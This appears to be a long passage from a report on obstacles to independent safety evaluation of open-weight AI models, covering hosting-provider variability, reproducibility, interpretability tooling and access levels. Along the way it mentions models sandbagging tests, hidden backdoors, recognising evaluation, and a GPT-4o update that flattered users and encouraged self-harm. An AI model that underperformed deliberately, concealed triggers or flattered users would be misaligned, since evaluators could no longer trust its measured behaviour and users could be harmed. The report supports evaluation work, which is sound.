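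CAISI's figure is so small that it probably reflects only differences between repeated attempts at the same 41 tasks, not uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks. Reported scores vary a little even on the same benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report from earlier in July and 24% in the joint assessment.

The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation than their number. All 41 involve the same piece of software, so they provide little evidence of how well K3 attacks other targets. The main conclusion, that K3 was well behind the best US models, is still fairly well supported. K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average, and the network test supports the same conclusion. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain.

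UK AISI said in July that it intended to give K3 the same tests as other open-weight models once K3's weights were public. The tests include 70 shorter cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. In early December, the list of updates from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, had an item on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 but no fuller assessment of K3.

The UK institute has since tested K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a version of K3 with further training. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published less than five weeks after the weights came out, reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. The institute can evidently test a model of this size soon after its release. But these results can't replace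 a test of the original K3, because the extra training may have made K3.1 Pro better at cyberattacks.

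## Testing through hosting providers

Few evaluators can set aside sixteen data-centre GPUs, and many therefore test very large models through a hosting provider. The provider chooses the engine, precision, chat template and parser, and the evaluator sees little more than the model's name and the text that comes back.

### What happens to a routed request

A router adds more choices of its own. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a guide to one of the large routers, describes how it handles a request:

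1. The router sets aside hosts that the user has excluded. If the user has set a limit on output length, it also sets aside hosts that can't produce a response that long.
2. It compares the remaining hosts on speed, reliability, the price users actually pay and whether tool calls come back well formed.
3. It picks a host at random, giving those that compare well a larger share of the traffic.
4. If the request fails, it picks again from the hosts that are left.
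5. Later messages in the same conversation go to the same host while that host still has the earlier part in its cache.

An evaluator who sends 1,000 separate prompts will therefore usually get answers from several hosts. By default, a host that doesn't support one of the evaluator's settings can still receive the request and ignore the setting. The evaluator can forbid this, and can also name one host and turn off the fallback to others. Even then, the evaluator may get more than one version of the model. DeepInfra offers Google's Gemma 4 31B through an 8-bit endpoint and a "turbo" endpoint, and a request that names only DeepInfra can go to either.

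The rule for choosing hosts also changes. In mid-2026, OpenRouter still assigned ordinary requests mainly by price, with each host's chance of selection proportional to 1/price². A host that charged $1 per million tokens was nine times as likely to get a request as one that charged $3. For requests involving tools, the company had begun in March to move hosts with poor results to the back of the queue. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), the company's announcement, reports that this change raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated airline customer-service test from 69% to 74%. An evaluator who tested the model before and after the change could have mistaken the higher score for an improvement in the model.

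Testers have a harder time finding out what the host does with the request. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) describes problems from running an AI assistant that has handled millions of messages through the router. In September 2026, 10 of 27 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash did not state the precision of their weights. Moustafa also sent one prompt to 23 hosts at three levels of reasoning effort, and four hosts seemed to ignore the setting. Some hosts' parsers let tool calls through as ordinary text, and other hosts reported success but returned no answer. Two hosts of MiniMax M3, a model that accepts images, replied as if the user hadn't sent an image.

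If an evaluation harness counts every response without harmful content as a refusal, blank responses will make the model look safer than it is. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists "safety wrappers" among the things that differ between hosts. If one of these wrappers blocks a dangerous request and returns an apology, the evaluator can't tell whether the model or the wrapper refused.

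### How much scores differ between hosts

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on a mathematics test, AIME 2025, at each of 11 hosts. Willison reported that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure had 80.0% and CompactifAI had 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort. Within days, Azure and Groq rose to 93.3%, but Amazon fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

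Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, later tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs at each host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives results from Epoch's chart of 15 hosts. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at Together and Fireworks but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

These scores don't mean that Mancer and AtlasCloud were running a much less capable model. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then counted the question as wrong. If a share *e* of the questions fails in this way and the model solves a share *a* of the rest, then:

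score = (1 − *e*) × *a*

A model that solves 80% of the questions it answers would score 40% if half of the requests failed.

Epoch found several causes. Mancer and five other hosts rejected requests because of rate limits. Mancer and AtlasCloud also returned empty or cut-off answers. SiliconFlow, Friendli and Cerebras stopped responses at a lower token limit than they advertised. A few responses took more than ten minutes or repeated themselves endlessly. With gpt-oss-120b, Amazon Bedrock didn't get the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

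The route to a host matters as well. Fireworks was among the best hosts of GLM-4.6 when Epoch used its API directly, but through OpenRouter it rejected requests and returned empty or cut-off answers. (OpenRouter paid for the tests on its platform, though Epoch kept editorial control.)

Epoch scored errors as failures only to compare hosts. For the results on its benchmarking site, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. An evaluator who dropped the failed questions could make the score too high, because models tend to reason longest about hard questions, and those answers are the most likely to hit a token limit.

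OpenRouter regularly runs GPQA-Diamond and TAU-Bench Airline, a tool-use test, at each host. By September 2026, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had fairly similar scores. The table is based on Moustafa's copy of the 32-day averages for the model's July version.

| Host | GPQA-Diamond | TAU-Bench Airline |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Median of the 31 other hosts | 87.8% | 74.8% |
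| Nebius | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% |

All but the last four hosts in the table scored within about six points of DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* says the company uses this test as an inexpensive way to spot a broken endpoint, and that small differences may not be meaningful. A good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Sail Research, for example, scored 19 points below DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond but slightly above the median on tool use.

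The averages also don't show when a fault occurred. A host that scored 90% for half the period and 60% for the other half would average 75%, about the same as DigitalOcean.

No other host came within three points of DeepSeek on tool use. One possible reason is that DeepSeek ships its V4 models without a standard chat template, so other hosts have to adapt its scripts or recreate the format. The default settings of inference engines could also contribute.

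The precision that hosts declare explains little of the variation between them. The median GPQA-Diamond score was 87.9% for the five hosts that declared 4-bit weights and 89.0% for the eleven that declared 8-bit weights. Oliva blames tool-call parsers more than quantization, and says hosts differ most when a model has just come out. Kimi K2 had support in vLLM and SGLang on its first day, but getting everything right still took weeks. Epoch likewise found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators who want to warn people quickly about a dangerous model therefore have to test it soon after release, when hosting is least dependable.

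### Repeating a test

Researchers who classify text with language models often choose open-weight models and set the temperature to zero so that others can reproduce their results. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) show that this isn't enough when requests go through a router. Using OpenRouter, they had eight models classify sentences from British manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, across 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. When they used their own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

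Requiring 100 identical labels is a strict standard. If each label had a 1% chance of differing from the usual one, the chance of all 100 matching would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Most individual labels could therefore still have been reliable despite the 26% figure. This much variation might barely affect a measured average refusal rate, but it could easily prevent an evaluator from reproducing a particular harmful response.

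Using a single host would not have solved the problem. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within hosts, possibly because batch size changes with the number of other customers. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* found a similar contrast across eight models and five API providers. At temperature zero with fixed seeds, models behind an API reproduced their outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

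### How a faulty host affected a safety finding

Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which works only if people can understand it. Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often lapsed into nonsense while reasoning and then gave coherent answers.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected a badly configured host and reran the R1 experiment with the same code but a different one. The experiment used 100 GPQA-Diamond questions without the answer options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o rated how hard the reasoning was to read. The average rating was 4.3 with the original host, Targon, but only 2.3 with Novita, where no response scored above 5. Both hosts apparently used 8-bit weights.

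R1 also gave fewer incorrect answers at Novita (29%) than at Targon (40%). This suggests that Targon's set-up was the faulty one, because a fault is much more likely to lower a model's accuracy than to raise it. Jozdien found the new results convincing and accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. Jozdien also wrote that testing the model's capabilities at different hosts would have been better than relying on OpenRouter's labels.

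By the April 2026 rerun, neither host named in Jozdien's configuration still offered R1 through OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own API had dropped the model too, so there was no official service to compare with. nostalgebraist could still use Jozdien's saved outputs. Without them, it would have been much harder to show that the host was responsible.

### Checking a host against a known score

Careful evaluators can avoid many of these errors. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models, including R1, with the scores that developers had published or endorsed. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, for Llama 4 Maverick (Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67.0%). For R1, DeepSeek reported 71.5% and Epoch measured 71.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

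The comparison can't rule out modest errors. Epoch's score for Llama 4 Maverick had a standard error of 2.8 points, so only a difference of more than about 5.5 points (1.96 × 2.8) would have been statistically significant. The comparison also covered only one model per developer and one benchmark.

Some of the agreement may also come from how evaluators work. According to Epoch, they have to experiment with hosts and try to reproduce known scores. An evaluator who stops looking for faults once the scores match will tend to agree with the developer, even if the developer's score is slightly too high. The agreement is still good evidence that careful work can prevent errors as large as those Epoch found for GLM-4.6.

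Epoch calls this work laborious and costly, and says it is one of the main reasons evaluations of open models take so long. It also requires a published score, which developers rarely provide for refusals. An evaluator could instead run the same refusal test on the developer's own service and on another host, then compare the results, provided neither has added a safety filter.

However, Epoch warns that developers' services often have weaker data security than other hosts, so evaluators may not want to send them private questions. OpenRouter's default settings also allow hosts that store prompts and may train on them. Evaluators can exclude those hosts, and those with secret questions about biological weapons have good reason to.

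### METR's problem with Qwen2.5-72B

In June 2025, METR published tests of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, all run through OpenRouter. Each model attempted each of 131 software and research tasks eight times. METR used these results and a set of shorter tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 31 minutes for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 5 minutes for Qwen2.5-72B.

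METR allowed the two R1 models eight million tokens per attempt and the others two million. It expected a higher limit to substantially help only Qwen2.5-72B, but the API was too unreliable to run that model for longer. The five-minute estimate for Qwen2.5-72B is therefore probably too low. METR's range of uncertainty for the model was already wide, from about 2 to 11 minutes.

Long agent tests are especially vulnerable to unreliable hosting, because a single failed request can end an attempt. If each request fails with probability *f*, an attempt that needs *n* requests has this chance of finishing:

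(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an attempt takes 200 requests and each has a 1% chance of failing, only 13% of attempts would finish. Retrying each failed request once would raise this to 98% if failures were independent, but an outage can make the retry fail too. If the router sends the retry to another host, the attempt may finish on a different set-up.

Popular models can have this problem too. Qwen2.5-72B was still among the more heavily used models in the requests that Li, He and colleagues sampled in late 2025 from AI Ping, their company's service.

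METR listed the temperature for each model but not the hosts, so another evaluator couldn't recreate the setup. Even if the choice of host had a moderate effect on the results, it probably wouldn't overturn METR's main conclusion that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. METR's estimate for the newer R1 already ranged from 13 to 64 minutes.

### When nobody hosts the model

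If no company hosts a model, only evaluators who can run it themselves can test it. Hosts have little reason to offer models that few customers want. In the AI Ping data, the five most popular of 16 model families received 87.4% of the requests, and 23 of the 29 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

Hosting providers may not offer the version an evaluator needs, even when the model family is popular. Fewer hosts offered the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen than the general ones. To learn how a stage of training changed a model's refusals, a researcher needs the versions from before and after that stage. The data come from one company's service and cover mostly well-known models, so they probably understate the problem for small developers.

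Hosts may also offer a model late, because they need an engine that supports it. Kimi K3 initially required an experimental version of vLLM, so a host that used only regular releases would have had to wait until August 2026 or choose another engine. There seem to be no published figures on how long such delays usually last.

Hosts also withdraw models, sometimes within a year. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and Epoch included it in its comparison of hosts. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 Thinking API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* marked the model as deprecated and listed only two hosts, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. Moonshot AI's own service wasn't listed. Other companies may still have hosted the model, because Artificial Analysis lists only the services it tests.

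DeepSeek V4 Flash lost hosts even sooner. The July version had at least 27 hosts on OpenRouter in early September, but OpenRouter's page for it listed 18 in December.

When hosting providers drop a model, it becomes harder to check old findings or compare models over time. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether newer Kimi models refuse more dangerous requests than K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking's weights can still be downloaded, but they barely fit on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. If the remaining hosts drop the model, evaluators without such a server won't be able to run the full-size version.

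### Testing the weights or testing a service

Many people use large open-weight models only through a host, so one could argue that evaluators should test hosted services with all their faults. This is right if the question is how safe a particular service is. Li, He and colleagues describe such a service with eight variables:

*S* = (*v*, *p*, *π*, *W*, *C*, *L*, *R*, *t*)

Here *v* is the version of the model, *p* the provider, *π* the interface, *W* the context length, *C* the price, *L* the speed, *R* the reliability and *t* the time of measurement. An audit of the weights covers only *v*, while an audit of a deployment covers the model as one provider runs it at a particular time, including any safety filter.

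A hospital choosing a host for a patient chatbot needs an audit of the model as that host runs it, because the wrong chat template could lead the chatbot to give dangerous advice even if the original model would have done better. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs an audit of the weights, because a determined attacker can download the model, set it up properly and leave out the host's filters.

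As with a compressed copy, a dangerous ability that appears at one host almost certainly exists in the weights, unless the host has changed the model or given it extra tools. But a failure or a refusal rate may not hold for the weights, for other hosts, or even for the same host a month later.

An evaluator who wants to know what users typically experience may also have to test several hosts. In December 2026, the busiest endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash on OpenRouter handled only 19% of the model's tokens there, so testing only that endpoint would have left out the other 81%.

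Comparing a host with a properly configured copy of the same weights can show whether a problem comes from the model or the host. Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing such comparisons in August, starting with GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It runs the official weights on its own set-up and reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on that set-up. To make the same comparison for refusals, an evaluator would still need to self-host the model or find someone who could.

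## Access to model internals and the debate over red-teaming access

Hosting providers mostly return text, and evaluators can't settle every question about a model's safety from text alone. A model that fails a test of hacking ability may lack the ability, or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers could look the same in both cases. An evaluator who can also read the model's activations or retrain it has more ways to find out which explanation is right.

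### Why evaluators asked for more than black-box access

The debate began with closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret and decide what outsiders can see. Two papers from 2024 set out the main demands. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argued that auditors need to examine a model's internals and know how the developer built it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith red-teamers or suspend their accounts. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, which can violate a company's terms of use.

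Public weights largely remove the threat of suspension, because an evaluator who self-hosts doesn't need an account with the developer. Deeper access is a harder problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) explains why prompts alone are not enough. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and their wording affects the result. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. If a backdoor responds only to one sequence of five tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>25</sup> sequences to try.

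Even slightly deeper access can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". An evaluator who can see token probabilities reads the 30% directly. One who sees only text has to estimate it by repeating the request, and after 100 attempts the estimate still has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite this saving as one reason to give evaluators token probabilities. They also want evaluators to have a version of the model without safeguards and a reliable way to identify the version they tested, so that a developer can't quietly release a different one.

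Developers have reasons to refuse. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and activations might help someone reconstruct the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. If *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs to know, there is a privacy problem when the two overlap:

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

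The problem is mutual if the model's owner needs test questions that the evaluator wants to keep private. Evaluators may withhold questions because a developer could train on them or because some contain dangerous information. Because of the training risk, the ARC-AGI reasoning test's organizers ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld another set.

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's main reason for refusing access, and evaluators who host the model themselves can keep their questions private. The remaining obstacles are missing information and the practical work of accessing the model's internals.

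### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access includes token probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data.

The paper then proposes three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at AL3. The paper offers these levels as an interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely.

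Practice has lagged behind. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters, but no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model when the paper came out in January 2026. The researchers relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

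An open-weight release doesn't fit any of the three levels. The table applies the taxonomy to a typical one.

| Part of the taxonomy | Do public weights supply it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, outputs and visible reasoning | Yes |
| Token probabilities and control of sampling | Yes, if the engine returns them |
| Activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Yes, with suitable tools and enough memory |
| Versions from earlier in training or without refusal training | Only if the developer publishes them too |
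| Safety filters that the developer runs around the model | Only if the developer publishes them too |
| Information about training data | No, except for a few fully open models |
| Deployment settings, such as the system prompt and tools | Partly |
| Internal test results and transcripts | Only what the developer chooses to report |
| Time | Unlimited after release, but none before it |

Public weights therefore give testers the model access of AL3, but often with less information than AL1 requires. The missing information can change what a result means. If a model seems to know little about dangerous pathogens, its developer may have removed that material from the training data, or the model may know more than it will say. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that studies of data filtering have had mixed results,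 and that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report how much data they removed.

Evaluators also miss out on engineering help when a developer simply publishes a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint someone to coordinate each outside evaluation, but people who download the weights have no such arrangement. When a set-up fails, they have to search the documentation or ask strangers, as early users of Kimi K3 did.

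Unlimited time to test an open-weight model after release is less useful because the developer can't recall the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company couldn't have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Outside testers can still warn people about problems in an open-weight model and influence the next release.

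### Are closed models unsuitable for research?

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or explains models. They give three reasons:

- **Versioning:** Results for one version of a closed model may not hold for the next. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.
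- **Credit assignment:** A researcher can't tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from the instructions, filters and tools around it.
- **Information restriction:** Text alone can't answer some questions. Suppose a story says that a camper without a pillow stuffed an old sweater with something. To test the model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher might compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water". The model's single most likely word may be neither.

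The paper makes an exception for existence proofs, where a single output from a closed model is enough to show that such a system can do something. A working recipe for a nerve agent would qualify, but a refusal rate would not.

Michaelov and colleagues accept that open-weight models can require expertise and substantial computing resources, but argue that this doesn't make results from closed models any more reliable. That is true, though a badly configured open model can also produce unreliable results. If an evaluator can't check the chat template or the parser, testing a closed model on its developer's own service may measure that service more accurately than testing the open model measures its weights.

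The paper suggests that researchers can use the Transformers library, inexpensive hosting and shared research services. It says that hosting services "all resolve the versioning problem". But hosts can change the engine or settings behind a model's name, or drop the model, and their filters bring back the credit assignment problem. The paper also warns that software and hardware can affect results, and it recommends recording both. Self-hosting an exact revision solves the versioning problem, but only for people who can do it.

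### Why a running API isn't enough

The Transformers library gives researchers access to activations, but it is slow on large models. Faster engines such as vLLM process many requests at once and split the calculations across several GPUs, but they normally return only the output. An evaluator may spend days getting such an engine to work and still be unable to inspect the model's activations.

Researchers must first find the part of the model they want to examine. The code for one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) refers to "model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj", which is in the model's seventeenth layer because Python counts from zero. GPT-2's code uses different names for the equivalent parts. In a Kimi K3 layer with 896 experts, "neuron 394" is ambiguous unless the researcher also names an expert.

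Interpretability libraries, which help researchers study a model's internals, vary in how they handle different model designs. TransformerLens converts each model's weights into a standard format, so the same experiment can work on several designs. The conversion probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B took 20.6 seconds to load in TransformerLens but only 6.0 in NNsight, another library. More importantly, someone has to write a conversion for each new design. NNsight works with any PyTorch model and keeps the original names of the model's parts, so researchers can start sooner but have to find the right layer themselves.

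Several tools now give access to model internals in fast engines as well. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described vLLM as offering only black-box access when they published their paper. *vLLM-Lens*, available from a UK government software account, adds hooks to the engine, which are small functions that run when the model reaches a chosen point in its calculations. It has to track which tokens belong to which request because vLLM mixes tokens from different requests. vLLM Hook, by Ko and Chen (2026), is another plug-in for the same purpose.

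vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens when its developers generated 1,000 responses from a 30-billion-parameter model and saved the activations from one layer. They had optimized vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster, which may have favoured it. It was also 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of NNsight 0.6.3. A newer version of NNsight was already narrowing the gap on a single GPU, and NNsight had reached version 0.8.4 by June 2026.

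These tools can fall behind the engines they extend. At the time of the comparison, NNsight's vLLM version worked with only one release of vLLM. Kimi K3 needed a much later release, so a tool limited to the earlier one couldn't have read the model's activations without an update.

Fine-tuning usually needs far more memory than running a model. With one common method, which uses 16-bit weights and an optimizer called Adam, each parameter requires:

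- 2 bytes for the weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would affect the training objective
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for running the model at 16 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB instead of 16 GB, before counting activations. The same method would need about 45 TB for Kimi K3, roughly the combined memory of 320 H200 GPUs.

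Low-rank adaptation, a less demanding method, leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, whereas a typical pair of matrices added for it might have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. But the evaluator still has to hold the whole model in memory and use software that can calculate gradients, which inference engines generally don't do.

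Evaluators have reason to fine-tune open-weight models because users can modify these models to remove their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. The refusal rate of the published weights is therefore a poor measure of the risk from someone willing to change them. Evaluators have to test modified versions as well to estimate that risk.

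### An activation-reading experiment

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a particular kind of information in a model's activations. A researcher could build one to detect lies as follows:

1. Collect responses that are known to be honest or deceptive, for example from role-playing scenarios that give the model a reason to lie.
2. Choose a layer, run each response through the model and save the activations for every token. Researchers often read the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer adds to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers.
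3. Train the probe to turn each list, *h*, into a probability of deception, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))). Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is high for lies and low for honest responses.
4. Apply the probe to new responses and average its scores across the tokens in each.
5. Compare the scores with the correct labels, and with the guesses of a judge who sees only the text.

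The last comparison matters because a probe adds little if it does no better than a careful reader. Even a very accurate probe might be picking up another difference between the two sets of responses, such as their subject. Testing the probe on new responses about different subjects would help rule that out.

vLLM-Lens makes this practical for very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples. The test took 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, using sixteen H100 GPUs. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it took about two minutes with two GPUs. These are measurements of speed, not of how well the probes detected lies. The developers also cite research that found signs of Kimi K2.5 recognizing when it was being tested, but no such signs in smaller models, which suggests that evaluators can't always use a small model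 as a substitute.

### Running an experiment on shared GPUs

Most interpretability researchers have worked on weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and compared the largest model each one studied with the most capable open-weight models available. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering barriers may be part of the reason, but their survey can't show how large a part, because some researchers prefer small models whose workings are easier to trace.

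Their solution is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that keeps large models loaded on GPUs and lets many researchers share them. In their example, the prompt is "The truth is the" and the researcher changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment runs like this:

1. NNsight downloads a description of the model without its weights, so the researcher can write code that refers to particular layers.
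2. The researcher's code sets the three neurons to 10 at the last token and marks the model's output to be saved.
3. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a record of which values to read or change and where, and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the GPUs that hold the model. They run the model and make the changes along the way, without altering it for other users.
5. NDIF returns only the saved values. The next word is now something like "lie" instead of "truth".

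Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the neurons affect the output. The same code can run on the researcher's own computer or remotely on NDIF, depending on one setting. In the researchers' tests, NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters because it had already loaded them.

Sending a calculation to the model also avoids large data transfers. At 16 bits, one layer of Llama 3.1 70B produces 16,384 bytes of residual-stream data per token, or about 33 GB for 1,000 responses of 2,000 tokens each. A researcher who runs a probe on the server needs to download only its scores.

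In spring 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* page listed various sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also gave gpt-oss-20B as an example, and said that NDIF could load other models on request, including versions from partway through training, which could help an evaluator find out when a behaviour first appeared. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so the models on the list were well behind the strongest open-weight models.

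NDIF's service is free, but not everyone can use it. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The sign-up page describes all the models as "open for public use", which is hard to reconcile with that rule. lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, a guide to a library for training probes, warns that only users in the US have access. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. Eligible users who don't write code can run experiments on NDIF in a web browser.

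### The European pilot

Researchers at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested a European version, eDIF, in May and June 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 researchers applied and 16 took part, from seven countries. The organizers considered each applicant's expertise and whether the hardware could run the planned experiments, so the pilot shows little about how beginners would manage.

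The main server had eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, or 384 GB in total. That is too little for Kimi K2 Thinking, let alone Kimi K3. The main models were GPT-2 and two versions of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2, whose weights take up less than 1 GB, took up a whole GPU.

The server handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day, but it sometimes froze, and models split across several GPUs occasionally crashed. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. The team moved part of the system to another university's cluster, which had much larger AMD GPUs. That cluster didn't allow Docker containers, which NDIF relies on, and it gave each job a fixed time limit, whereas a shared service has to run continuously. Public supercomputers may therefore need considerable changes before they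 can host such a service.

Participants rated eDIF 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. Those figures would fit a group of only six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. Users asked for newer models, including Qwen and Gemma 3. The team planned to keep the server running for selected pilot users and was negotiating for access to H200 GPUs.

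Shared services also bring back the evaluator's privacy problem, because researchers who use NDIF or eDIF have to send their prompts to somebody else's server.

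## Which models get tested, and by whom

No evaluator has the time or money to test every open-weight model, so each must choose. The obstacles described so far make some models much more expensive to test than others. It is harder to tell whether these obstacles also affect which models get independent testing, because the best-known models tend to have the best software support.

### A hypothetical budget

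Suppose an evaluator has a budget *B*, and each model has a set-up cost *F* and a running cost *R*. The number of models the evaluator can cover is:

*n* = *B* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator with 100 hours of staff time can cover ten models if each takes 2 hours to set up and 8 hours to test. If set-up takes 42 hours, the same evaluator can cover only two. An evaluator with 40 hours could test four of the models that are easy to set up but none of the hard ones.

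Set-up time is less of a problem for large institutions because they can run many tests on a model once it works. For example, CAISI put GLM-5.2 through nine capability benchmarks and three private tests of security and safeguards. If set-up takes *F* hours and running each test takes *R* hours, an evaluator who runs *k* tests spends *F*/*k* + *R* hours per test. The hard model takes five times as long as the easy one for a single test (50 hours against 10), but only 1.4 times as long per test when the evaluator runs twelve (11.5 hours against 8.2).

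Popular models also become easier to test. If twenty evaluators want to test a model that takes 50 hours to set up, the first can publish a working set-up, and the others may need only 2 hours to reuse it. If only one evaluator is interested in the model, that evaluator must still spend the 50 hours. Some models may therefore be easy to test because many people want to test them, so a correlation between software support and outside testing wouldn't show that better support leads to more tests.

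The formula leaves out the time needed to write the test. If that takes *D* hours, the evaluator can cover (*B* − *D*) ÷ (*F* + *R*) models. *D* can be by far the largest use of time. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes how a small team wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish and tested several models on them. The team spent about $1,750 on prizes for people who contributed problems and $290 on computing, mostly API credits. It estimates that three full-time staff could repeat the work in three to four months, or roughly 1,400 to 1,900 hours. Setting up ten hard models at 42 hours each would add 420 hours. Set-up time therefore matters most to evaluators who run existing tests on new models.

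### RAND's review of 37 model families

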